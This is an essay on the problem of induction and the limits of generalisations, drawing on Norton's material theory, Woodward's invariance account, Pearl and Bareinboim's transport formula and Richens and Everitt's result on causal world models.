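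The guarantee does not determine whether the network ignores the red pixel. If *F* contains both *x* and *x* ⊕ *y*, both make no errors on photographs with red pixels, so the algorithm must choose between them arbitrarily. Either choice satisfies the bound, which covers only new photographs from the same source. Someone who wants the network to ignore the pixel has to exclude *x* ⊕ *y* from the model or rank it lower, and the reason to do so comes from knowledge of animals and cameras.

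Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model still needs justifying, as does the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Justifying these soon relies on beliefs that did not come from machine learning, which raises the ordinary problem of induction. They add that method and model are much harder to separate in deep neural networks, where nobody states the bias as a well-defined set of candidates.

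### Bismuth and wax

Norton's *material theory of induction* applies a similar idea to inference in general. He begins with a pair of inferences:

- A few pieces of bismuth, a chemical element, have melted at 271°C, so every piece of bismuth melts at that temperature.
- A few pieces of wax have melted at 91°C, so every piece of wax melts at that temperature.

Chemists infer from some samples of bismuth that all bismuth melts at the same temperature, and they trust this kind of inference enough that textbooks give melting points based on a few measurements. The same inference about wax is weak. Both have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", so their form cannot explain the difference. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when, in other cases, a great many are not. He thought that anyone who could answer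 this would have solved the problem of induction.

Norton argues that we can infer one bismuth sample's melting point from another's because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. No such fact holds for wax, which is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls the fact that justifies an induction its *material postulate*. The induction is still not a deduction, because the uniformity holds only generally. Sulphur, for example, has several forms with different melting points. The postulate also supports inferences about only some properties, such as melting point, and not about others, such as a sample's shape or location.

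The same inference can become good when the facts change. Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, notes that physicists can measure the mass of one electron and generalise to all electrons, but nobody can generalise from the mass of one gold coin to all gold coins. If a single government held a strictly enforced monopoly on minting gold coins and made only one kind, by a very reliable process, weighing one coin would be enough.

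Norton adds that licensing facts justify an induction whether or not the person making it knows them, just as someone can make a valid deduction without knowing the name of the rule. Knowing more still makes people better at induction. Before Antoine Lavoisier and his successors established modern chemistry, it was hard to tell which properties were likely to be the same in all samples of a substance. Once chemists had learned which substances were elements and compounds and which were mixtures, they could generalise from far fewer samples without adopting a new rule of inference. Norton concludes that scientists should reduce the risk in an induction by looking for evidence about the facts that license it, because a claim about elements is much easier to investigate than the general reliability of inferring "all" from "some".

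### The case against universal schemas

Defenders of a general schema can try to repair it by adding a condition, such as allowing the inference to "all As are B" only when the As form a uniform group. Norton replies that they must then define "uniform". If the definition mentions chemical elements, the schema no longer covers every subject. If it does not, "uniform" can mean only "such that the inference works", and the condition is circular. He thinks every proposed schema faces this choice between being universal and being workable, and he supports this by examining three families of accounts.

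The bismuth and wax example covers one family of inferences, those from instances to a generalisation. Accounts in another family count evidence in favour of any hypothesis that entails it, which is far too permissive. The claim "this triangle's angles sum to 180° and Freudian psychology is true" entails that the angles sum to 180°, but measuring the triangle does not support Freudian psychology. The measurement would support Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, because a fact about space connects the two. If space has the same curvature everywhere, the angles of one triangle determine which geometry holds.

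A common proposal is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that entails the evidence. For example, when a straight line and a more complicated curve fit the same points, scientists usually choose the line. Norton replies, in an argument similar to Goodman's, that whether a relationship is a straight line depends on the variables. The distance a stone falls from rest makes a curve when plotted against time and a straight line when plotted against the square of the time. For growth, scientists prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits equally well, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth. They prefer it even though the exponential corresponds to a polynomial with infinitely many terms. In Norton's view, appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to facts of this kind.

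Probabilistic accounts form the remaining family, and Reiss gives a case in which they work well. Suppose that 15% of a population has a disease, and that a test detects 95% of the people who have it and correctly clears 99% of those who do not. For a randomly chosen person who tests positive, the probability of having the disease is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.01 \times 0.85} \approx 0.944 .$$

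Every number in this calculation is a fact about the test or the population. Reiss contrasts this with the discovery of a black bird of an unknown species on an island. The prior probability that all birds of the species are black might be 1/2, if the options are black and not black, or 1/6, if there are six main colours, or much less, since the spectrum is continuous. Probability theory gives no basis for choosing between these. Norton argues that the probability calculus gives little guidance until someone supplies such numbers, and that each set of numbers creates a small inductive logic suited to one subject.

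Reiss agrees with Norton that the known universal schemas fail, but points out that a survey of existing accounts cannot prove that none will ever work. Alan Baker has proposed keeping the schemas as defaults, to be set aside when there is reason to doubt them. Norton replies in *Author's responses* (2021) that a default has to be right most of the time. The schema "all observed Fs have been G, therefore the next F will be G" is nearly always wrong if *anything* may stand for F and G. It seems reliable only because people illustrate it with well-chosen terms such as "emerald" and "green".

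Norton and Sterkenburg and Grünwald all hold that a general procedure cannot select a conclusion until someone adds assumptions about the case at hand. Norton goes further and rejects all general schemes of induction, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general methods that take a model as an input. They disagree mainly about whether the procedure itself still contributes to a sound conclusion. It appears to, because with the same model and data, minimising training errors leads to the best available rule and maximising them leads to the worst.

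### Where the licensing facts come from

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are generally uniform. By Norton's theory, some other fact had to justify that induction, and people presumably learned that fact by induction too. This regress looks like Hume's problem of induction, with facts in place of rules.

Norton's original reply compares this regress with the one that faces a universal rule. Justifying a rule of induction by its record requires an induction about inductions, then another about those, and nobody has carried out such a series. Scientists, by contrast, trace one fact back to others whenever they give their reasons. Norton leaves open where that chain ends. It might stop harmlessly at plain facts of experience, and he argues that critics have not shown that it must end badly.

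Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn have argued that each fact used to justify an inference must itself be supported by a more general one, until only a sweeping claim about the uniformity of nature is left. Norton denies that support in science has this layered structure, and compares mature science to an arch in which each stone helps to hold up the others. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, quotes an example Norton gave in 2014. When astronomers fit a curve to the observed positions of Venus, they choose an ellipse because Newton's inverse-square law of gravity entails elliptical orbits. But the orbits also support the law. Newton showed that if the force weakened with distance at any other rate, the ellipses would slowly rotate, and the rate of rotation would reveal the true exponent.

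Critics also ask how scientists could build a structure of inductions that, like an arch, cannot stand until it is complete. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* answers that they adopt a claim that licenses an inference as a provisional hypothesis, use it, and look for independent support later. If they find none, they have to withdraw the conclusions they based on it.

This is a good reply to the charge that mutual support is empty, because observation could have broken the circle between the law and the orbits. A rotating ellipse would have counted against the exponent. It is a weaker reply to Hume, because every observation that has tested the arch lies in the past, and each fact in the arch has a rival like "grue". One such rival is that samples of an element have uniform melting points if melted before 2030 and varying ones otherwise. Observation would support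 a whole science of such rivals equally well. Norton considers the demand for anything more misplaced, and compares it to the doubts of an engineer who finds every beam of a structure well supported but still wonders whether it can stand. That comparison is convincing when the doubt concerns one inference and the rest of science can be taken for granted. But Hume doubted all inferences from experience at once, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it far from clear that Norton escapes this doubt.

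### Induction with almost no background knowledge

The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggested a more direct test. If induction requires licensing facts, nobody should be able to make a reasonable induction without background knowledge of the subject. Yet people seem to do so when they notice a striking regularity in something they do not understand.

Richard Dawid built a case of this kind from one of Norton's own examples, which Peden sets out in detail in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* A point mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow it to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment and in any direction, although nothing pushes it, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. If the mass slid off after exactly 16.8 seconds in each of 20,000 trials, one should surely expect the same in the next trial. But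 the only background theory available does not specify when the mass will move, so on Norton's view no fact seems to license the prediction.

Norton replies that the answer depends on whether the results make the experimenters suspect that the theory is incomplete. If so, they will look for a better theory, and facts from that theory will justify the prediction. If they remain certain that the theory is complete, they should not make the prediction, just as a gambler who is sure that a roulette wheel is fair should not expect black again, even after 20,000 blacks in a row.

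Peden finds neither part of this reply satisfactory. The results do not count against the theory, because they are as compatible with it as any others would be. The gambler, unlike the experimenters, knows that each spin is independent of the last and that the chance of black is 1/2. The theory of the dome assigns no chances, so it does not rule out learning from the trials.

Peden's own defence of Norton uses a fact about large samples. Take a finite population in which a proportion *p* has some property, and consider all its subsets of size *m*. When *m* is large, the share of subsets in which the proportion lies within *ε* of *p* is approximately

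$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^{\gamma} e^{-t^2}\,dt, \qquad \gamma = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m}{2p(1-p)}} .$$

The worst case is *p* = 1/2. With *m* = 20,000 and a margin *ε* of one percentage point, *γ* is 2 and the share is about 99.5%, so nearly every set of 20,000 trials resembles the whole population of trials. Unless there is reason to think the observed set is an exception, the experimenters may conclude that all or nearly all trials end after 16.8 seconds, and so expect the next one to do the same. Dawid's original example had only 100 trials, so the share reaches 99% only for a margin of about 13 percentage points.

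This saves the prediction but somewhat weakens the theory. The fact that licenses the inference is now mostly mathematics, plus the information that the trials are finite and number at least 20,000. Peden insists that it is still a contingent fact about one population, but it looks much like the general procedures with local inputs that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend. Peden also assumes that "slides off after 16.8 seconds" is a legitimate scientific property, unlike "grue", and acknowledges that Norton's theory still needs an account of what counts as a reason to distrust a sample.

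Suppose a cook records the boiling points of 20,000 kettles, all on the coast. Nearly every set of 20,000 from all the kettles that people will ever boil resembles the whole collection in its range of boiling points, but the cook's set does not. Someone who knows only the size of that set has good reason to generalise from it, but will be wrong. To see the problem, they must already know that location affects the boiling point.

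### Facts and known facts

Skeels accuses Norton of holding two theories. Norton sometimes writes that facts license inductions whether or not anyone knows those facts, and elsewhere that to learn a fact by induction "we must already know a fact".

Skeels argues that if the facts alone are enough to justify an inference, Hume's problem disappears for everyone, including defenders of universal schemas. They can say that "some As are B, therefore all As are B" is justified wherever the facts happen to be favourable. Kelly had made a similar complaint. People also could not tell which inferences were licensed, so they would get no help in deciding which to make. If knowledge of the facts is required, the regress returns. Skeels thinks Norton's arch does not stop it, because the stones hold one another up by relations of inductive support, which itself needs justifying.

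Norton answers that he has one theory, which addresses two questions. The first is which inductions are good, and his answer is those that a true fact licenses. The second is how anyone can know that a particular induction is good, and his answer is by establishing that fact. He tells Skeels that a sympathetic reader should have little trouble keeping the questions apart, although he admits in his reply to Reiss that his writing conflates them. He also welcomes any defender of schemas who resorts to facts as a convert to the material theory.

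The distinction removes the inconsistency. A chemist before Lavoisier who generalised from a few samples of bismuth made a good inference, because the fact about elements was already true, but made a bad one when generalising from a few samples of wax. The chemist could not have told from the reasoning alone which inference was good. Skeels is right that an account of what makes an induction good gives no guidance to someone in this position. As Norton accepts, the chemist would need further evidence about bismuth and wax.

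### Local licences and stated limits

Norton sums up his theory in the slogan "All induction is local". "Local" describes the facts that justify an induction, not the scope of its conclusion. The conclusion about bismuth covers every sample, anywhere and at any time. The fact that justifies it, that elements are uniform, holds in chemistry and has no counterpart for waxes, coins or cats. So the theory gives no reason to restrict every generalisation to the place where someone learned it.

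A generalisation can be sound without anyone stating the fact that justifies it, and many are. Stating that fact helps when someone has to decide whether to rely on the generalisation in a new case. A chemist who knows that the generalisation "bismuth melts at 271°C" depends on bismuth being an element can see that the same reasoning does not extend to an alloy of bismuth.

The most informative way to state a rule's limits may be to explain why the rule holds, rather than to describe where it was learned. If a cook reports a figure and adds "I measured this in my kitchen", a stranger can't tell whether another kitchen is similar enough for the figure to apply. The stranger can tell if the cook adds "This holds because the air pressure here is one atmosphere". The cook can always say where the figure was measured, but may not have discovered why it holds.

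Even experts often leave the limits implicit. Norton's favourite example is Marie Curie's conclusion, from a few tiny samples, that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. She could generalise from so few because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Norton first reported her generalisation as covering all samples. After criticism from Pat Corvini, he accepted that Curie and her colleagues had probably meant all samples "prepared under comparable conditions". He calls this phrase a vague gesture at something very complex. Spelling it out would mean specifying the temperature of the solution, the rate of evaporation, the walls of the vessel, the way of heating it, the impurities and any crystals already present. Some of these conditions also changed the boiling point in Chang's flasks. Curie could not have known which of them mattered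 without experiments she had not done.

Some limits of learning algorithms also go unstated. A Bayesian algorithm requires its user to specify a prior distribution, which makes that part of its bias explicit. But the user doesn't have to state the assumption that new cases will come from the same source as the training examples, and the program runs the same way when that assumption is false. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the most common label among the closest training cases, requires the user to state even less. Its bias lies in the distance measure, which determines whether a cat photograph with a yellow pixel is closer to photographs of other cats or to photographs of other things with yellow pixels.

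## Generalisations that stay true under specified changes

A cook who knows that water boils at 100°C because the air pressure is one atmosphere also knows that a change in pressure would make the figure wrong. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, builds a general account of explanatory rules on this kind of knowledge. Philosophers had usually divided true generalisations into laws of nature, which hold without exception, and accidents, which merely happen to be true. Many rules in biology and economics fit neither group, because they have exceptions but still help people explain and control things. Woodward proposes asking which changes a rule would still hold after. The rule is *invariant* under those changes, and their range is its *domain of invariance*.

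### The nailed barometer

Suppose that in some region falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. The rule "when the barometer falls, a storm follows" is then reliable for anyone who only observes the barometer. To find out whether the barometer itself causes storms, someone has to change its reading by a method that has no other connection with the weather. Woodward imagines an experimenter who lets a random number generator choose a high or low reading, moves the dial there and nails it in place. Storms then occur regardless of the reading, so the rule fails.

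Nailing the dial is an *intervention*, a change to one variable that affects a second variable, if at all, only through the first. Woodward gives four conditions. Let *G* be a rule that connects *X* with *Y*. A process *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if:

1. *I* changes the value of *X*, and the change in *X* is due entirely to *I*.
2. According to *G*, this change in *X* should change *Y*.
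3. *I* changes *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
4. *I* has no correlation with other causes of *Y*, apart from those that lie on the route from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

A drug trial can violate either of the last two conditions. If patients recover because learning that they are being treated gives them hope, the experimenter's action affects recovery by a route other than the drug. If the treated patients were healthier to begin with, the action is correlated with another cause of recovery. In either case, the trial does not show what the drug does. None of the conditions requires a person to act, so a natural process can also be an intervention.

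### Background conditions and the rule's own variables

The law of gravity relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. It still holds if we paint the bodies another colour, which changes a background condition, or move them apart, which changes a variable in the law.

Even accidental generalisations stay true under many background changes. Woodward's example, "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader. But if we read it as a rule about what happens when things change, it falsely implies that a penny placed in the pocket would become a dime. The barometer rule also holds under many remote changes but fails once someone fixes the dial in place.

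The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, does better. If we hold the volume of a gas fixed and raise its temperature from 300 to 330 kelvin, the law gives a 10% rise in pressure, and the pressure does rise by about that much. On Woodward's account, a rule can explain something only if it survives at least some interventions on its own variables. It need not survive all of them, and the gas law fails at very high pressures. (Woodward also argues that scientists do better to state such limits separately from the law.)

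Any rule learned by observation may fail when someone acts on it. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could use this pattern to reduce unemployment by raising inflation, but the economist Robert Lucas argued that it would break down if they tried. In his account, higher inflation lowers unemployment only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a change in their own favour, and they soon stop making that mistake. If Lucas is right, the century of data supporting the curve did not show that governments could rely on it to set policy.

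### Degrees of invariance

Woodward takes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 described a driver measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. On a flat, dry road the driver can establish this relation very accurately and use it to control the car. The relation fails on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs. The physical laws that govern the engine hold through all these changes, and any change that would break those laws would also break the pedal rule. In this sense the laws are more invariant than the rule, and van der Waals's equation is more invariant than the ideal gas law.

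Often neither of two domains contains the other, so they can't be compared this way. Woodward thinks scientists in each field also treat certain changes as especially important because of what they have already discovered. For example, economists don't much mind that brain surgery could make people stop behaving in their own interest, but they do mind if a rule fails when people receive new information.

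In these terms, the cook's rule holds under interventions on its own variable, temperature, since heating the water to 100°C makes it boil on any day at the coast. The rule fails when air pressure, a background condition, changes. The vapour-pressure law includes air pressure as a variable.

### One spring in the universe

People easily confuse the number of things that obey a rule with the range of changes the rule survives. Woodward calls the former its *scope*. Consider a version of Hooke's law for one particular sort of spring,

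$$F = -K_s x,$$

where *x* is the distance by which someone stretches the spring, *F* is the force with which it pulls back and *K*<sub>s</sub> is a constant for springs of that sort. Other springs have other constants, and most things are not springs, so the rule has a narrow scope. It might still hold over a wide range of stretches and surroundings. Even if the universe contained only one such spring, the rule could be highly invariant, and we could use it to explain why that spring pulls as hard as it does.

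A generalisation can also hold everywhere without staying true under changes. For example, every region of space one metre in radius contains background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This doesn't describe a way of changing one thing by changing another, and its truth depends very delicately on how the universe began.

A rule's scope is the range of actual things it covers, while its invariance depends on whether it would still hold if things were different. Suppose a rule describes a plastic spring, and a copper spring happens to have the same constant. The copper spring adds to the rule's scope but, in Woodward's view, not to its invariance, because there may be no sensible way to change a plastic spring into a copper one, or none that keeps the rule true throughout the change.

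The cook's rule that water boils at 100°C has a wide scope because so many kitchens lie near sea level. But testing it with a vacuum pump would reveal more about whether it holds when the pressure changes than boiling water in thousands of those kitchens. This is one reason people usually prefer varied evidence to repeated evidence.

### Is the account circular?

Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms. The process *I* must cause a change in *X*, and it must not affect *Y* by another route. Explaining "*X* causes *Y*" as "*Y* would change under an intervention on *X*" therefore seems circular.

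Woodward agrees that his account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but denies that it is viciously circular. His conditions for an intervention require knowledge of other causal relations, but not of whether *X* causes *Y*. The experimenter with the nail needs to know that the nail fixes the dial and that the random number generator has no link with the air pressure. Neither fact settles whether barometers cause storms. People discover the effects of *X* by experiment, which would be impossible if identifying an intervention on *X* already required knowing those effects.

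In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward also argues that his account is not empty, because it disagrees with its rivals. His account implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, since watering would have changed the outcome. On theories that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect, the failure to water is not a cause. Nancy Cartwright objects that under Woodward's account, nothing can be called a cause if nobody can carry out the relevant intervention. Woodward replies that the account requires only a fact about what would happen under the intervention, whether or not anyone can perform it.

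These replies deal with the charge of triviality, but they don't help someone who has no causal knowledge, because every experiment relies on some. Norton's account of induction also relies on prior knowledge.

### Equal areas in equal times

Woodward also holds that rules that stay true under a wider range of changes often give deeper explanations. Imbert (2013) disputes this in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* by comparing two explanations of Kepler's law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

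The first explanation uses angular momentum, *L*. For a planet of mass *m*,

$$|L| = 2m\,\frac{dA}{dt},$$

where *dA*/*dt* is the rate at which the line sweeps out area. A general theorem of mechanics equates the rate of change of *L* with the torque, or turning effect, of the forces on the planet. The sun's pull points straight along the line, so it has no turning effect about the sun. *L* therefore stays constant, and so does the rate. The theorem also gives the change in this rate when other forces act.

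Newton used geometry to explain why a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He divided the planet's motion into equal steps of time. With no force on it, the planet would cover equal distances along a straight line, so the triangles it swept out around the sun would have equal bases and the same height, and therefore equal areas. If the sun pulls the planet at the start of a step, the end point of that step moves parallel to the line between planet and sun. That line is one side of the triangle, so the triangle keeps the same height above that side and the same area, however strong the pull is.

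Neither explanation has a domain of invariance that contains the other's, so Woodward's comparison cannot rank them. Imbert thinks Newton's is clearly better, because it leaves out the exact relation between force and acceleration, which makes no difference to the law of areas. A rule that covers many changes has to include a lot of information, some of which will be irrelevant to the fact we want to explain. He would therefore measure an explanation's depth by the range of circumstances in which it shows that the fact would stay the same. He concedes that Woodward's measure suits people who want to control something, such as a car in varied conditions.

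Imbert has a good case about explanation, but for judging how far a generalisation holds, the two explanations give different and equally useful information. Newton's argument establishes that Kepler's law holds for a pull of any strength as long as it points at the sun, which covers much of the law's domain of validity. The torque theorem describes how the planet moves once another force has made the law fail.

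### Carrying a trial result to another population

Medical researchers face this problem when they test a drug in one population and want to use it in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that writers on this subject had mostly listed threats, which are reasons a result might not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to state the assumptions under which a result would transfer, and to derive from them how to adjust it. They suggest that researchers prefer to list threats because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

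Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in young patients and by 5 in old ones. Researchers learn this from a randomised trial in which 80% of patients are young, but only 30% are young in the population doctors want to treat.

| Group | Share in trial | Share in new population | Recover without drug | Recover with drug | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 20 |
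| Old | 20% | 70% | 40% | 45% | 5 |

The average effect in the trial is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In the new population it is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points, if patients of a given age respond to the drug as they did in the trial. Using the trial average for the new population would overstate the benefit by nearly 80%.

Pearl and Bareinboim write the calculation as a *transport formula*:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

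Here *P* refers to the trial population and *P*\* to the new one, *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. *do*(*x*) means that an intervention sets the treatment to *x* for everyone, rather than letting patients choose it. In the new population, the formula gives a recovery rate of 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 45% = 52.5% with the drug and 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 40% = 43% without it, which is the difference of 9.5 points. The first factor in the sum comes from the trial, and the second requires only a count of young and old people in the new population, so doctors do not need a second trial.

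### Diagrams of where two populations differ

Pearl and Bareinboim trace the formula to a century-old practice in demography and add a way to decide when it is correct. A statistician's review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), criticises Pearl's later popular book for presenting such problems as having once seemed hopeless, when statisticians already had methods for adjusting between populations.

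Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst adds a square node, labelled *S*, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. They call the result a *selection diagram*. In the drug example, *S* points to age. The absence of an arrow from *S* to recovery represents the assumption that patients of the same age respond alike in both places. The transport formula is valid if the outcome is independent of *S* once the treatment is set by intervention and *z* is known.

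Replacing age with a variable that is merely correlated with it can make the formula wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of language skill, which I illustrate below with my own numbers.

Suppose two cities have the same mix of ages, 80% young, so that the drug's average effect is 17 points in both. The researchers record language skill instead of age. In the trial city, all the old people and a quarter of the young have high skill. The high-skilled group is therefore 40% of the population, and half of it is young, so the drug's average effect in that group is 12.5 points. Everyone with low skill is young, and the effect in that group is 20 points. In the second city, people learn earlier, so half of the young have high skill and the high-skilled group grows to 60%. Adjusting the trial's result for skill gives 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.5 points for the second city, whereas the unadjusted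 figure of 17 was already correct.

If the second city had more high-skilled people because it had more old people, the result would have needed some adjustment. We cannot tell from the data on skill, treatment and recovery whether age was the reason, because nobody measured it. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, not a statistical one.

The right formula also changes when the treatment itself affects *z*. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol, and lowers it by a different amount in the new population. If nothing influences both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol, the correct weights are *P*\*(*z* | *x*), the distribution of cholesterol levels among people in the new population who take the drug. But a difference in how readily people seek treatment needs no correction, because randomisation in the trial has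 already removed its influence.

### When no formula exists

The drug might act differently in the new population even on patients of the same age, perhaps because of an unmeasured genetic difference. The diagram then needs an arrow from *S* to recovery. If the drug lowers old patients' recovery rate there by 5 points, the average effect is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points. The trial would have produced the same results as before, so it can't detect this difference.

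Records from the new population may still provide the answer. If no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, doctors can compare those who took it with those who did not, without using the trial. But if sicker patients take the drug more often and nobody has recorded how sick they were, this comparison mixes the drug's effect with that of illness. The trial results reflect a different mechanism, so no formula can combine them with the local records to give the right answer. Researchers have to run a new trial or make further assumptions.

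Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists. The procedure cannot check whether the diagram is right. Analysts have to know, at least roughly, where the two populations may differ, and if they put an *S* on every variable, nothing carries over from the trial. The hardest part therefore still depends on knowledge of the subject, as Norton would expect, but the method identifies which pieces of that knowledge the conclusion depends on.

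### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Pearl and Bareinboim show how causal knowledge lets people adapt a result to new conditions. A learner might perhaps adapt equally well without such knowledge, by relying on some other inductive bias. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that for a large enough set of changes it cannot. Their "agent" is anything that makes a decision from some observations in order to achieve a goal, such as a doctor or a trained classifier. They measure its performance by its *regret*,

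$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

which is the average utility of the best possible policy, *π*\*, minus that of the agent's own policy, *π*. Suppose that someone knows an agent's best decisions under every distribution shift in a certain large set. Richens and Everitt prove that these decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it may miss some weak causal links.

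The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent has to bet on whether there will be a storm, and sees nothing beforehand. It bets on a storm if the probability is above one half. Storms normally occur on 30% of days. The agent is then told that a machine will create a storm with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The probability of a storm becomes *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which reaches one half at *q* = 2/7. An observer who sees the agent switch its bet at 2/7 can work backwards to the 30%.

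The observer can find causes in the same way. If someone fixes the barometer's dial at "low" and tells the agent, a good agent still switches at 2/7, because the dial has no effect on the weather. If someone instead lowers the air pressure, and this raises the chance of a storm to 45%, the agent switches at 1/11. The observer learns from the bets alone that air pressure affects storms and barometers do not.

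The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment in ways that matter to its utility. This covers prediction and classification, but not a robot that moves things about. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that some shifts require a different policy.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions. In one such exception, a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so it has no influence on the best decision. These exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a continuous distribution.
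- The agent does well under all mixtures of *local* interventions, which change a variable's value without consulting any other variable. The set includes interventions on variables that the agent never observes.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.

The last assumption strengthens the result, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least as much. The most restrictive assumption is success under all local interventions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and who has to assess them well without trial and error. A doctor who could do this for every possible treatment would have to know how the relevant diseases, symptoms and side effects cause one another, but real doctors and models handle far fewer changes.

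The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policy contains the same information as one. The agent need not store this information as a diagram or reason with it, because a huge table listing the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem.

The result means that training a classifier on labelled examples to cope with any known shift in either the features or the labels requires knowing whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Even unlimited data from a single training distribution generally cannot show which is true, so no algorithm can guarantee success from such data without further assumptions. Unlabelled examples from the new distribution can help in principle, as can data from several environments. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation use data from several environments to look for relationships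 that hold in all of them.

An agent that copes with fewer shifts may need to know less about the causal structure, but Richens and Everitt expect that its decisions would still reveal part of it. A cook who can adjust to any altitude must understand something of how air pressure affects boiling, but need not know anything about dissolved air.

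## Whether the limits must be written into the generalisation

When a rule holds under some changes and fails under others, people who pass it on can treat its limits in several ways. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, for example, fails at very high pressures. A textbook writer can put the limit inside the law ("at moderate pressures, *PV* = *nRT*"), give the bare law and add in a separate sentence that it holds at moderate pressures, or give only the equation and trust readers not to use it at very high pressures. Philosophers disagree about whether the first two are equivalent.

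### Limits inside the rule

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, whom Woodward quotes, give the usual reason for thinking that a law of nature cannot have exceptions. A law says that whenever one condition holds, another does too, so a single case of the first without the second shows that there is no such law. On this view, *PV* = *nRT* is not a law as it stands, and the real law is a longer sentence that excludes every gas that would break it.

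It is hard to write every limit into a generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that John Canfield and Keith Lehrer published in 1961. A thread breaks when it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength, unless a magnet counteracts the weight. We can add "and there is no magnet", but we must also exclude everything else that could keep the thread from breaking. Canfield and Lehrer argued that definite conditions can never replace the phrase "and nothing else interferes", because each attempt needs another phrase of the same kind.

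The computer scientist John McCarthy found a way to put limits into a sentence without listing them. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, he writes *ist*(*c*, *p*) for "*p* is true in context *c*". "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of US legal history. A program that has *ist*(*c*, *p*) can enter *c*, reason with *p* as if it needed no qualification, derive *q*, and leave with *ist*(*c*, *q*). This is like making an assumption in a proof and discharging it later, except that a context can stand for infinitely many assumptions, of which people know only some. A conversation, for example, can be named as a context even though nobody could list everything the two people in it take for granted.

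A name does not tell a program where else *p* is true. For that McCarthy uses *lifting rules*, which connect what is true in one context with what is true in another. In his example, a small theory of toy blocks contains the rule that if *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*. The theory does not mention time. A program needs to use it in a larger context where blocks move about, so that every fact belongs to a particular situation:

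1. The program knows that block *A* is on block *B* in situation *S*<sub>0</sub>, written *on*(*A*, *B*, *S*<sub>0</sub>).
2. One lifting rule gives each situation its own context, in which the same fact appears without the situation, as *on*(*A*, *B*).
3. Another lifting rule says that the small theory holds in all these contexts, so the program can infer *above*(*A*, *B*) there.
4. A rule like the one in step 2 turns this back into *above*(*A*, *B*, *S*<sub>0</sub>).

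The program has used a theory of motionless blocks in a changing world without rewriting it. However, step 3 depends on the claim that the theory holds in every situation, and the notation does not supply any evidence for that claim. McCarthy also gives a more cautious rule for lifting a proposition from *c*<sub>1</sub> to a context *c*<sub>2</sub> that makes no more assumptions:

$$\textit{specializes}(c_1,c_2)\wedge\neg\textit{ab}(p,c_1,c_2)\wedge\textit{ist}(c_1,p)\supset\textit{ist}(c_2,p).$$

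Here *ab* stands for "abnormal". If *p* is true in *c*<sub>1</sub>, it is also true in *c*<sub>2</sub> unless it is an exception. The formula lets a program record exceptions, but someone still has to find them.

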